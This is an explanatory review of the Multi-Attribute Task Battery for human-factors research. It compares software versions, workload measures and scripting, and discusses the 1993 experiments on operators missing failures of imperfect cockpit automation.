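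Researchers also need to take care when averaging detection rates across blocks with different reliability. Suppose a participant catches one of two failures in a high-reliability block and all seven in a low-reliability block. The mean of the two detection rates is 75 percent, but the participant caught eight of nine failures, or 89 percent. The mean is lower because it gives each failure in the high-reliability block three and a half times as much weight as each failure in the low-reliability block.

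### The price of rare failures

The simplest way to get a more precise detection rate is to script more failures, but this makes the automation less realistic. A cockpit system that overlooked one fault in eight would be unusable, even though 87.5 percent counted as high reliability in this experiment. With the same 16 faults every 10 minutes, more realistic levels would take far too long to test:

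| Automation reliability | Failures per hour | Time needed for 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 42 | 29 minutes |
| 87.5% | 12 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 99% | About 1 | 21 hours |
| 99.9% | About 0.1 | 208 hours |

Raising the number of faults would not help much. To have seven failures in a 10-minute block at 87.5 percent reliability, the experimenter would need 56 faults, or one about every 11 seconds. The red light would be on for almost a third of the block, and few real operators see so many faults. But if the number of faults is fixed, the experimenter cannot change reliability without also changing the frequency of failures.

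Frequent failures can also change the behaviour under study. Each failure a participant catches reminds them that the software is fallible and gives them a reason to check the gauges more often. A design with many failures gives a more precise estimate, but it measures how people monitor software they have repeatedly seen fail.

Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99 to 100 percent reliable until then. That is plausible, since people have little reason to check software that reliable, but an experiment with 87.5 percent reliable automation cannot confirm it.

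Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used only one automation failure in a 30-minute session. Each session therefore yields one detection or one miss, and the detection rate is the percentage of participants who caught the failure. If about half of them catch it, a study needs 25 participants in each condition for a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 100 for a standard error of five.

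## Later versions and open-source reimplementations

NASA's 1992 report included the program's source code, written in Microsoft QuickBasic, so any laboratory could adapt the battery to its own experiments. Several did, including the Catholic University group. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes two other early adaptations. In MINUTES, the Minnesota Universal Task Evaluation System, Hancock and colleagues dropped the radio task. In STARFIRE, Hancock and Scallen laid the tasks over a textured three-dimensional scene, hoping the results would generalise better.

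NASA's program recorded events but left researchers to calculate most of the scores. Mills and Gilliland (1994), in *An Improved Version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB)*, presented a revision and MATPROC, a program for reducing the data. By 2010 the original was too old for current computers, and laboratories began to rewrite it.

### Versions from the Air Force, NASA and Tennessee State

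The US Air Force published its version first. Miller (2010), in *U.S. Air Force-Developed Adaptation of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, introduced AF-MATB, which keeps the look and tasks of NASA's program but makes experiments much quicker to prepare. The experimenter enters the number of events for each task in a window instead of typing every event into a script, and the program schedules them so that they don't overlap. It also writes a summary of each participant's performance, but researchers who want to study changes during the session still have to work through the event log.

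The 2014 update, documented by Miller and colleagues, added more features for research on automation. Two settings determine how long the software takes to correct a gauge fault and how long an automation failure lasts. The program keeps separate logs for the automated gauges and the automated fuel task. It can also send a signal through a serial or digital port when an event occurs, so that researchers can match events to other data, such as a recording of brain activity. Some of the new modes follow published experiments, including Molloy and Parasuraman's study of a single failure.

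AF-MATB also has an information-throughput mode with its own performance summary. Information throughput is the rate at which a person takes in information and responds to it, usually in bits per second. In principle, this rate could measure steering and radio calls on a common scale, but the researcher would still have to decide how much information a task like fuel management contains, since it has no single correct response.

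The tracking task in AF-MATB looks similar to NASA's on screen, but the circle moves differently. NASA's program moves it with a sum of sine waves, while AF-MATB sets a range for its speed and another for the time between changes of direction at each level of difficulty. "Moderate" tracking therefore involves a different kind of drift in each program.

NASA released its own replacement, MATB-II, in 2011. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery II (MATB-II) Software for Human Performance* (Santiago-Espada, Myer and colleagues, 2011) describes two files that control a session, one with general settings such as timeouts and the other with the list of events. Both are in XML, a text format that labels every item with tags. Researchers still write the events by hand, but the program warns them if the times are out of order or a required event is missing. It plays the radio messages from audio files,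 so the experimenter no longer needs a second computer with a voice card.

MATB-II writes one output file for the whole session and one for each task. It also records when someone pauses the session or when the program's window loses focus, which happens if the participant clicks on another window. Without that record, a researcher could mistake an interruption for a lapse of attention.

MATB-II was less suited to experiments on monitoring automation than the Catholic University revision. According to Vogl and colleagues, MATB-II can automate only the tracking task. NASA's software catalogue describes it more broadly ("component tasks can be automated or manual"), but the user's guide describes an automatic mode only for tracking. Automatic tracking gives participants no gauge faults to catch, and researchers couldn't add automatic gauges because NASA did not release the source code.

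*Generate_MATB_task*, from the American research organisation MITRE, is an open-source program that writes scripts for MATB-II. Verdière (2018) published *MATB*, a modified replica of MATB-II in Matlab, in connection with research on pairs of operators.

Students at Tennessee State University also used Matlab to build TSU-MATB, which appeared in 2017. Its main addition was access to participants' scores during the session, which an experimenter can use to change the difficulty or to give the participant a visual or audio cue when performance drops. TSU-MATB departs further from NASA's design than the other versions, and leaves out the scheduling window and the display of pump flows.

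### The case for OpenMATB

Cegarra, Valéry and colleagues (2020) wrote in *OpenMATB* that the programs that had replaced the original were incompatible with one another. They wanted a version that researchers could customise, extend and use to repeat one another's experiments.

The developers found 681 publications that referred to the battery by April 2018, more than half of them since 2010. Most of the newer programs came without source code, so a researcher who needed a new feature often had to write another version. Laboratories then had difficulty documenting their changes, sharing their additions and repeating one another's studies.

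The developers saw several obstacles to replication. Some versions, such as TSU-MATB, did not try to reproduce the original closely. Without source code, nobody outside the original team could check a program for mistakes, including timing errors that would distort reaction times. The developers also considered the 1992 script format crude, and XML so wordy that even small changes were cumbersome.

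The developers also cited a large replication project in psychology, published in 2015. Only 36 percent of the repeated experiments gave a significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. That project covered psychology in general, so it doesn't show that a result on the battery failed to replicate, or that differences in software caused any failure. The developers made a stronger practical argument that nobody can repeat an experiment exactly without knowing its tasks, settings and events.

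### How OpenMATB works

OpenMATB is written in Python. A central scheduler keeps the time and reads the scenario, a plain text file of timed commands. When a command is due, the scheduler passes it to the relevant plugin, a separate file that contains one task or function. The `sysmon` plugin runs the lights and gauges, `track` runs the circle, `communications` runs the radio, and `resman` runs the fuel.

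The program loads only the plugins that the scenario uses, so an experimenter can remove the radio task by leaving it out of the scenario. Other plugins show questionnaires or send signals to external equipment. A researcher who needs an extra task, such as a distractor, can write a plugin for it without rewriting the rest of the program.

All the data from a session go into a single log. Each row gives the time, the type of entry, the plugin, the item and its value. The entries include key presses, changes on the screen, scripted events and performance measures. In the sample log that accompanies *OpenMATB*, one row records the circle about 99 units from the centre on one axis and 149 on the other. Researchers can use such rows to calculate the RMS error over any period, though the file quickly becomes very long.

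The scenario schedules all the tasks to stop at exactly two minutes and 30 seconds, but in the sample log the program carries out the stop commands one after another, about 16 milliseconds apart, which is roughly the time a typical screen takes to refresh. This delay hardly matters for a reaction time of several seconds, but researchers who match events to brain activity should use the logged times rather than the scripted ones.

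### Scripting an automation failure

Each line of a scenario starts with a time in hours, minutes and seconds, followed by the plugin and a command. If the command changes a setting, the new value comes last. The following lines automate the gauges for ten minutes and include one automation failure:

```
0:00:00;sysmon;automaticsolver;True
0:00:00;sysmon;start
0:00:33;sysmon;automaticsolver;False
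0:00:34;sysmon;scales-1-failure;down
0:00:45;sysmon;automaticsolver;True
0:10:00;sysmon;stop
```

1. The first line turns on `automaticsolver`, the setting that hands a task over to the software.
2. The second starts the system monitoring task.
3. At 33 seconds, the third line turns the software off.
4. One second later, the fourth line moves the first gauge's pointer down. With the software off, this is the automation failure.
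5. The fifth line turns the software back on at 45 seconds.
6. The last line ends the task after ten minutes.

The fifth line assumes that an uncorrected fault clears itself after 10 seconds, as in the Catholic University version. With a longer timeout, the software would be back on before the fault ended and might correct it.

The start, fault and stop lines come from the developers' example, which reproduces a low-reliability block from the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. The other three lines use a documented setting, with times chosen for illustration. A researcher should test the sequence before using it, because the gauge window has a text field for the automation mode, and a change in that text at 33 seconds would reveal the failure.

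OpenMATB has no single setting for the reliability of its automation, but experimenters can script the required reliability fault by fault, despite Vogl and colleagues' objection that it offers no way to manipulate reliability. Scripting takes more work than entering a percentage, but it lets experimenters choose exactly which faults the automation misses. Previously, researchers who wanted to repeat the 1993 experiment had to modify the original program's source code.

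### Changes since the first release

The first version of OpenMATB ran on Python 2.7. The developers released version 1.1 as both source code and a ready-to-run Windows program. OpenMATB's GPL v3 licence allows anyone to run, study and modify the software and share the changes.

Later releases require Python 3.9 and can automate all four tasks. The scheduling window can show a timeline for each task, and the tasks can display an alarm when a response is overdue. A new plugin sends the log to the Lab Streaming Layer, a system for synchronising data from different devices. The program records performance measures as they become available, so researchers have less to calculate afterwards.

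Two of the changes brought OpenMATB closer to NASA's program. The circle in the tracking task now follows the path that Comstock and Arnegard specified, and a gauge pointer freezes for 1.5 seconds after a correct response. The developers wanted to make experiments repeatable, but the first release used a different tracking path from the original. Because they listed the correction, readers can tell whether the difference affects a study, provided that the study names the release it used.

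The scenario language has also changed. Current scenarios mark a broken pump with the word `failure`, whereas older ones used −1. To run an old scenario, a researcher may need the matching release or may have to update the commands.

### The US Army's version

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) based its version on TSU-MATB. McCurry, who had directed the students at Tennessee State, worked on both. USAARL MATB keeps the four types of task but changes some of them. The system monitoring task has four lights and no gauges, so participants no longer have to judge whether a moving pointer has left its normal range. They respond to each light with a button on the joystick. The target in the fuel task is 2,000 units, compared with 2,500 in NASA's program and OpenMATB. Working pumps can also switch off at random, and the participant has to notice and turn them back on.

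Experimenters can add background chatter to the radio, or reverse the tracking task so that the participant moves the square to the drifting circle. They can change almost every colour on the screen and simulate colour-blindness. To prepare a session, they enter the settings in a window that shows where the events fall. If they share these settings and a seed, the number from which the program generates the sequence of events, another laboratory with the software can reproduce the sequence without the full script.

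While the tasks continue, a tone prompts the participant to rate their workload from 1 to 10. The experimenter sets how often this happens, such as every 30 seconds or every minute, and the participant has 10 seconds to respond. The scale then returns to zero until the next prompt. A zero therefore means there is no current rating, and including zeros in an average would understate the workload the participant reported. Vogl and colleagues chose this method because people in real operations can't stop for the questionnaire used in earlier versions, though they admit it is imperfect.

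Automation runs through a panel called VOGL, short for virtual offloading guidance logic, which has an on/off switch for each task. It can work in three ways:

- **Chosen by the participant:** they turn the automation for any task on or off with the mouse.
- **Prompted:** when performance on a task falls below a threshold, a light behind its switch flashes to suggest turning the automation on.
- **Imposed:** the software takes over at a scheduled time or when performance drops too low, and the participant can't turn it off until a set time has passed or performance has stabilised.

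Forced handovers based on performance were new to the battery. They let researchers compare people who decide when to use automation with people who have no choice. Vogl and colleagues do not explain whose performance has to stabilise before the participant can take back control, although the software is doing the task at that point. If the software's performance counts, a low reliability setting could delay or even prevent the return of control.

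The program records the state of all four tasks about 20 times a second. It saves the raw samples, the averages and scores scaled from 0 to 100 in Excel and Matlab formats, so researchers need to do less processing than with a list of events. In the published formulas for the scaled scores, a faster response in system monitoring gives a higher score, but so does a larger error in tracking. The tracking formula is probably a mistake, because elsewhere the same paper counts the largest error as zero performance. Researchers should check the direction of the scores in the output before analysing them.

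### The versions side by side

The table below largely follows the comparison by Vogl and colleagues. "Failure scripting" means that the experimenter can make the automation imperfect, not that they can script ordinary pump or gauge faults.

| Version | Year | Owner | Source code | Automatable tasks | Failure scripting | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATB | 1992 | NASA | Published | Tracking and fuel | None | One file per task |
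| AF-MATB | 2010, updated 2014 | US Air Force | Not released | All four | Gauges and fuel | Event logs and a summary |
| MATB-II | 2011 | NASA | Not released | Tracking | None | Session file and one file per task |
| TSU-MATB | 2017 | Tennessee State University | Unclear | All four | Adjustable reliability | Event log, with scores available during the session |
| OpenMATB | 2020 | Cegarra and colleagues | Open | All four in later releases | Through the scenario, fault by fault | One detailed file |
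| USAARL MATB | 2024 | US Army | Not released | All four | Target score for each task | Raw samples, averages and scaled scores |

The entry for TSU-MATB's source code is "unclear" because Vogl and colleagues describe public source code as one of the program's aims but list the code as unavailable in their comparison.

OpenMATB is the easiest version to obtain and inspect, since its source code is in a public repository. Users of the later releases have to install Python, because the ready-made Windows and Linux programs are still listed as "coming soon". NASA's catalogue offers MATB-II for general public release, but NASA reports testing it on nothing newer than Windows 7. The Army's version is available on request from its developers, who also provide a manual. It runs on Windows, Linux and Mac without a Matlab licence.

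The other versions are less practical. The 1992 source code is in NASA's report, but modern computers can't run it without extra work. The Air Force has published the manual for AF-MATB, but a researcher would probably have to ask the laboratory for the program. It is unclear whether anyone outside Tennessee State can still get TSU-MATB.

### Why scores from two versions are not interchangeable

A researcher could use OpenMATB to repeat the low-reliability condition from the Catholic University experiment, in which the automation was 56.25 percent reliable. In each block, the software would leave seven of the 16 gauge faults to the participant. A participant who caught four of those seven would have a detection rate of 57 percent.

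The second researcher uses the Army's version and enters 56.25 as VOGL's reliability for the system monitoring task. In VOGL, reliability is a target score, and for this task the score depends on speed. The software responds to every light but waits before doing so:

Delay = timeout − (reliability × timeout / 100)

With a timeout of 10 seconds, the delay is 10 − 5.625, or about 4.4 seconds. The software handles all 16 events, so the participant has no failures to catch and the researcher can't calculate a detection rate. By the Catholic University version's definition, this software would be 100 percent reliable. Its delay is close to the four seconds that the Catholic University software took to correct a fault when it was working normally. A four-second delay would correspond to a reliability of 60 on VOGL's scale.

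The Army's version might be able to imitate a missed event, because the experimenter can set the reliability separately for each period of automation. At a reliability of zero, the formula delays the response until the light times out. Entering the same percentage in both programs is not enough, however, and the researcher would have to schedule periods of zero reliability and check that the panel did not reveal them.

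A reader who saw "56 percent reliability" in both papers could easily assume the conditions were the same. To prevent this, a paper has to either name the version and release, define reliability, and state the timeout, or include the script and settings so that others can check them.

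## How task load is set and workload is measured

"High load" means different things in different studies. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (2024), a systematic review, covers 19 studies that compared low and high load on the battery. The median rate was 3 events a minute at low load and 23.5 at high load. But the rates ranged from 0.6 to 17.2 for low load and from 9 to 65 for high load, so the low-load condition in one study had almost twice as many events a minute as the high-load condition in another.

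These rates describe the task load. Workload is the burden that load places on the person, and researchers' inferences about it depend on how they raised the load and what they measured.

### Three ways to raise the load

An experimenter can add tasks, schedule more events per minute, or make the circle in the tracking window drift faster.

Adding a task changes the kind of work as well as the amount. Someone who manages fuel while steering has to watch another window, press more keys and remember the state of eight pumps. If they then overlook a gauge, the cause may be mental strain or just that they were looking at the tanks. Prasetyo (2024), in *The use of multi-attribute task battery in mental workload studies*, reports a related criticism that varying the number of tasks mainly tests how people divide their attention, although working memory and planning also contribute to workload.

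Raising the event rate keeps the set of tasks the same, but frequent gauge faults give participants good reason to keep checking the gauges, so a higher rate may improve detection even as it makes the session more tiring. It also means more key presses, which matters when researchers record movement or muscle activity. The rate also affects how much each mistake counts, since one error in a block with two radio calls halves the score. When the gauges are automated, more faults also mean more automation failures, unless the experimenter raises the automation's reliability.

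Faster drift makes the tracking score worse even if the person steers exactly as before. Suppose the drift is a single wave that carries the circle 100 pixels to either side, and the person always corrects it half a second late. When the circle is moving fastest, it travels about 5 pixels in that half-second at 0.016 hertz, 20 pixels at 0.064 hertz and 35 at 0.112. The error grows sevenfold from the lowest frequency to the highest. A researcher using tracking error as a sign of workload therefore has to keep the tracking task's settings fixed and vary the other tasks.

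Many experimenters change several task demands at once. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, gave participants automatic tracking, one gauge or light fault a minute, no pump failures and at most two radio calls a minute in the easiest condition. In the hardest, participants steered by hand and faced 20 faults, at least two pump failures and at least eight radio calls a minute. The two conditions very likely differ in workload, but if performance also differs, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

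The order of the conditions can also affect performance. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* describes a 2014 experiment in which Bowers and colleagues switched participants between easy and hard stretches of tracking and system monitoring. After a switch from hard to easy, participants did worse than those who had easy work throughout. Researchers therefore need to vary the order of conditions between participants.

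Published studies often describe the battery's configuration in too little detail for readers to judge the task load. Of the 19 studies in the systematic review, five did not describe their configuration at all, and only seven described it well enough for someone else to repeat. The reviewers could not work out the total event rate in six.

Prasetyo found that researchers were similarly loose in choosing tasks. His scoping review, which maps how researchers use a method without pooling their results, covers 31 journal articles published between 1997 and 2018. About 80 percent varied the difficulty of the tasks, and 13 measured or estimated workload. Sixteen used all four tasks and seven left out only the radio task, but most authors didn't explain their choice. Prasetyo searched for the battery's name in titles, abstracts and keywords, and excluded conference papers and technical reports,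 so his sample is far from complete. Judging by the aims he lists, none of the 31 articles is about missed automation failures. Researchers who measure workload on the battery and those who study automation monitoring seem to have worked largely separately.

### The 1992 calibration

Before studying automation, Parasuraman and colleagues tested how sensitive their revised tasks were to changes in load.

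The researchers began with a tracking experiment in which error grew with the drift frequency. Twelve volunteers who were new to the battery steered for five minutes at each of three frequencies, half starting with the easiest and half with the hardest. They then did three more five-minute blocks at the middle frequency, and their error did not change significantly. The researchers had expected it to fall with practice, and suggested that people had already reached their limit in the first phase. Changes in tracking error in later experiments were therefore less likely to be practice effects.

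In the second experiment, the eight students performed all seven combinations of tracking, system monitoring and fuel management: each task alone, each pair, and all three together. Each combination lasted ten minutes. Four students worked up from single tasks to all three, and the other four did the reverse.

Alone, tracking went relatively well. The RMS error rose by 133.6 pixels when the students also had to watch the gauges and by 205.3 when they also had to manage the fuel. Accuracy on the gauges was near its ceiling with one or two tasks and fell somewhat with three, but the decline was not statistically significant. Reactions slowed much more clearly:

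| Score | Increase with one other task | Increase with both other tasks | Sum of the two separate increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, in pixels | 133.6 (gauges) or 205.3 (fuel) | 205.6 | 338.9 |
| Reaction time on the gauges, in seconds | 1.47 (tracking) or 1.75 (fuel) | About 3.2 | 3.22 |

The 3.2 seconds is the sum of the published differences between neighbouring conditions. The report's own figure for the difference between one task and three is inconsistent with those differences and is probably a misprint.

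Tracking and fuel management each delayed responses to the gauges, and the two delays were additive. The effects on tracking error were not additive. Adding the gauges raised tracking error by 133.6 pixels when tracking was the only other task, but by only 0.3 pixels when the students were also managing fuel. This pattern led Parasuraman and colleagues to suspect that the students were protecting their tracking.

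This explanation fits the numbers well, but there are others. The circle can drift only as far as the edge of its window, so tracking error cannot keep growing at the same rate. People who look away to the tanks may also glance at the gauges on the way back, with little further effect on their steering. Eye-movement recordings could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the researchers had none. The sample was also small, with only eight students.

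Fuel error varied too much between students to show a significant effect of adding tasks. The fuel task still added to the load, since tracking and reactions to the gauges both got worse when it was present.

The calibration showed that changes in task load affect performance on two of the three tasks. It did not show how workload changed, because the researchers did not ask participants how hard the work had been.

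### Asking people

Researchers usually ask participants to rate their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the 19 studies in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, the average score was 25.3 at low load and 62.8 at high load. Event rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in scores among the high-load conditions, but less than a quarter among the low-load ones.

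Those averages are only roughly comparable, because there are several ways to turn six ratings into one score. In the original method, people also compare the six scales in pairs and say which scale in each pair contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose someone rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, time pressure 70, performance 40, effort 60 and frustration 40. The plain average is 50. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1 in the same order, the score is 65. Pušica, Kartali and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Workload Classification and Tasks Detection in Multitasking*, averaged only mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, which would give this person 62.5.

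The performance scale causes a problem for research on missed failures. People who know they missed faults may rate their performance as poor, which raises their workload score. The misses would then contribute to the measure that is supposed to explain them. People who never noticed the faults have no such reason to change their rating. Leaving out the performance scale, as Pušica and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

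Researchers also have to choose when to ask participants to rate their workload. A rating after the session depends on memory and may reflect the last few minutes more than the whole. The battery can show the questionnaire at any time, but this interrupts the work. In the US Army's version, participants give a single rating while they do the tasks, which avoids the interruption but adds one more thing to respond to.

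### Inferring workload from performance

People can keep up their performance by trying harder as the task load rises, so their workload may increase while their scores stay steady. If their scores fall, they may be working near their limit, or they may have given up on a task and be working less.

Performance also does not always fall steadily as load rises. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* discusses a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people performed best at a moderate event rate. Their performance at low and high load did not differ significantly, so comparing only those two conditions would have missed the effect of load. Workload ratings, however, rose with the load.

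Some researchers have tried to combine the scores from all four tasks. An early NASA study, *Operational testing of a figure of merit for overall task performance*, gave 12 people a 20-minute trial at each of three levels of load and had them complete the NASA-TLX after 6, 12 and 18 minutes. The researchers converted each task's result to a standard score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and combined the four into one "figure of merit". The tasks' shares of the total changed as the load rose. The researchers argued that this could show how much keeping performance steady on one task worsened performance on the others, which is the question that the 1992 calibration raised.

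If a researcher calculates standard scores using a separate mean for each level of load, the average score is zero at every level. The researcher can then use the scores to rank participants within a level, but not to show that the harder level worsened their performance.

Heard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was no current method for combining the task scores. They put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, and took an unweighted average over the active tasks. They acknowledged that this ignored differences in task priority, and that it did not penalise a badly depleted tank enough, since fuel levels take time to recover.

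In research on automation, averaging over the active tasks can also make a person's performance appear to improve when it hasn't. A person who scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 on four tasks has an average of 0.70. If software takes over the fourth task and it drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.83, even though the person performs no better on the other three.

A combined score may still reflect workload better than the score on any single task. Bracken, Endsley and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance*, compared performance with blood flow in the front of the brain, measured with light sensors on the head. Scores on the separate tasks had weak or no significant correlations with blood flow, but a balanced combination of them had a strong one. The result is promising but too thinly reported to rely on, because the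 conference abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the correlations.

According to the same abstract, people ignored more and more of the events as difficulty increased, about equally across the tasks, but their error rates did not rise consistently. The 1992 students, by contrast, appeared to sacrifice the gauges to protect their steering. If people can drop events in either way, a researcher can't assume that extra load will affect the gauges first.

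### Signals from the body

Researchers can record physiological signals continuously without asking participants anything, but the results on the battery are mixed. In the studies that *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers, heart rate did not rise with load, although finer measures of heart rhythm and of the skin's electrical activity changed. People blinked less under high load on the three visual tasks. In two studies, theta activity, a slow brain rhythm, was higher over the front of the head in harder sessions.

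Pušica and colleagues recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG) of 50 people during two 51-minute sessions on MATB-II. They used four levels of load: watching a frozen screen, doing three tasks while tracking was automated, doing all four tasks, and doing all four with events about twice as frequent, except for radio events. They trained a neural network to identify the level from ten seconds of EEG.

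The network identified the two lower levels well but often confused the two higher ones. Participants did not know which level they were on, yet they rated the highest level as significantly more demanding, hurried and frustrating than the one below it. Their effort ratings did not differ significantly, and they made few errors at any level.

The two levels that the network confused had the same four tasks and differed only in pace. The level with three tasks lacked manual steering, and the researchers suggested that the network could have recognised it by the absence of brain activity related to steering. The same type of network could detect which of the other tasks a person was responding to. This explanation affects many other studies, because when an experimenter raises the load by adding a task, a classifier that appears to measure workload may only be detecting that task.

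In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) filmed 72 undergraduates working on OpenMATB. The camera was a webcam, which is much easier to use than an EEG cap. Each student did a two-minute and an eight-minute block at low, moderate and high load. At higher load, faults and radio calls came more often, the tanks drained faster and the target area for tracking shrank. NASA-TLX ratings after the eight-minute blocks rose with the load.

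Software located points on the face in each video frame, and the researchers calculated how far and how fast the head, pupils, eyelids and mouth moved. A classifier then predicted the load level from one-minute stretches of video with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for a classifier that used task scores and 33 percent for guessing.

The 85 percent figure is probably too high. The one-minute stretches overlapped by half, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so the training data often included half of a test stretch. Each student also did only one long block at each level, so the classifier could identify the level from how the student was sitting during that block, without detecting workload.

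The classifier's accuracy fell to 43 percent when the researchers tested it on students who were not in its training data. Task scores were more accurate for these students, at 51 percent. Classifiers trained on one student at a time reached 50 percent with two video segments per level and 73 percent with eleven, but individual results with eleven segments ranged from 23 to 98 percent. Classifiers trained only on a student's short blocks reached just 37 percent on that student's long blocks.

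It is also unclear what caused the movements the camera recorded. In this version of the radio task, students repeated the frequency aloud, so more calls meant more talking. Sale and colleagues linked the increase in mouth movement to these replies, and the lower head position to looking down at the keyboard. They thought the faster eyelid movements probably meant more frequent blinking, whereas earlier studies with the battery had found that people blinked less under load. These movements may help a computer estimate how much a particular person has to do, but they are weak evidence of that person's mental effort.

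### Whether workload explains missed failures

In the webcam experiment, students' tracking and fuel accuracy fell as the load rose, but their radio accuracy improved. Their accuracy on the gauges and lights improved from low to moderate load and then levelled off, while their reactions became slower throughout. A researcher could therefore report that load helped or hindered gauge monitoring, depending on whether they looked at accuracy or speed.

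Some of these changes may come from the scoring. Sale and colleagues measured the share of time the cursor spent inside the target area, so shrinking that area would lower the score of someone who steered as before. For the gauges, they subtracted false alarms from hits and adjusted for the number of events. If they divided by the number of faults, a person who caught every fault and pressed one wrong key a minute would score 50 percent with two faults a minute and 90 percent with ten.

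The direction of the change also differs from that in the 1992 calibration, in which accuracy on the gauges tended to fall as Parasuraman and colleagues added other tasks. Steering and fuel management give people a reason to look away from the gauges, whereas the other experiment made faults more frequent, which gives them a reason to watch. The 1993 experiments on missed automation failures also added tasks, so studies that only raised the event rate are a poor guide to them.

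In those experiments, people who had to steer and manage fuel as well as watch the gauges missed many more failures than people who only watched the gauges. This result supports a claim about task load. The claim that workload caused the misses is stronger, because it means that the extra tasks used up mental capacity and that people overlooked the pointers because they had too little left.

The participants may also have been looking elsewhere, or may have decided that steering mattered more. Parasuraman and colleagues argued in 1992 that eye position was a minor factor, because all the windows lay within about six degrees of the centre of the tracking window. But a faulty pointer is within the normal range part of the time, and someone watching the circle could easily miss a shift of a few pixels in a window off to one side.

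Slower reactions can also turn into misses. If the average delay in the calibration applied, a fault that a person would catch after 7 seconds when monitoring only the gauges would take just over 10 seconds to catch when doing all three tasks. A version that clears faults after 10 seconds would record a miss, even if the person was about to press the key.

Neglecting the gauges may even lower a person's workload ratings, because someone who stops checking them has less to do. Ratings may therefore stay level while misses increase, so level ratings would not prove that the task load was harmless.

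A better test would keep the failures the same, vary only the other tasks, and measure workload in the same blocks as the misses. If workload is the cause, people whose workload rises more should also miss more failures, even when they look at the gauges equally often. Checking this requires eye tracking as well as workload ratings. The misses can't serve as the evidence of high workload, because the explanation would be circular.

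*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* recommends checking a load manipulation with both a subjective scale, such as the NASA-TLX, and an objective measure, such as tracking error. Using both is sound advice, but tracking error may miss an increase in load if people maintain their tracking at the expense of other tasks. In the 1992 calibration, adding gauge monitoring to tracking and fuel management barely changed tracking error, while adding tracking to gauge monitoring and fuel management slowed reactions to gauge faults by 1.4 seconds.

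## The 1993 experiments on missed automation failures

When people do all the tasks by hand, steering and fuel management slow their reactions to gauge faults. Parasuraman's group next had imperfect software handle the gauges and counted how many of its failures people missed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants in all. Participants steered and managed fuel while software handled the gauges in the first experiment, and had only the gauges to watch in the second. A 1992 technical report by Parasuraman and colleagues had already described the first experiment and gives more detail on the method.

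### Why steady automation might breed complacency

An earlier experiment, described by Prinzel (2002) in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, looked for complacency and did not find it. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that advised them on potential collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Complacent participants should have overlooked the failures, but the actual participants responded to both, slowly to the first and faster to the second.

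According to Prinzel, Parasuraman's group thought the session had been too short and had given participants too little else to do. The first reason is weak, because the group's own participants began missing failures within about 20 minutes. The second fits incident reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which complacency is most likely when a pilot has many tasks besides monitoring the automation.

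The group based its hypothesis on what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person may form an uncritical impression of a device when they first encounter it, perhaps because the device doesn't seem important yet. When they encounter it again in the same way, the impression returns, and they don't reconsider it even if the device has become important. Langer listed routine, repetition and extremely high or low workload among the conditions that encourage this. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that all of these can occur in an automated cockpit.

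The researchers reasoned that complacency should depend on how consistent the automation is. A participant whose software misses two faults in every block has no reason to revise their first impression of it, whereas one whose software misses two in one block and seven in the next should keep a more open mind and go on checking. They therefore predicted that participants using automation of variable reliability would catch more failures than those using automation of constant reliability. They expected the two groups to perform equally at first and the difference between them to grow gradually.

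### The first experiment

Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 took part. After training, they practised all three tasks manually for ten minutes. The researchers asked them to give the tasks equal attention and told them afterwards how well they had done on each.

Once the gauges were automated, the researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel. Giving the gauges a lower priority probably contributed to the misses, but it can't explain a difference between the groups, because everyone received the same instructions.

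Each participant completed four sessions of three ten-minute blocks, with one of four reliability schedules:

| Condition | Reliability in blocks 1–10 | Failures in blocks 1–10 | Blocks 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 87.5% | 20 | Automation off |
| Constant, low | 56.25% | 70 | Automation off |
| Variable, starting high | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 45 | Automation off |
| Variable, starting low | 56.25% and 87.5% in turn | 45 | Automation off |

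### What the participants missed

Participants whose automation had variable reliability soon caught most of the failures, and their detection rate was above 80 percent after block 4. When reliability was constant, the rate stayed low for as long as the automation was on. The 1992 report plots this lower rate but doesn't give a number.

In the constant condition, participants whose software missed seven faults per block did not differ significantly from those whose software missed two. The researchers found this somewhat surprising. One would expect people to watch software more closely if it missed almost half of all faults.

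One possible reason is that people who miss failures don't find out how often the software fails, which can leave them with less reason to monitor it better. Suppose that participants in the low-reliability condition catch 30 percent of failures. In each block they see the software correct nine faults and notice about two of the seven it missed, so it appears to be about 81 percent reliable when the true figure is 56.25 percent. Participants who catch 80 percent notice between five and six misses, so to them it appears about 62 percent reliable.

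The comparison was also too small to show that the level of reliability doesn't matter. If the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly, each constant subgroup had six people. With one score per person, a comparison of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large.

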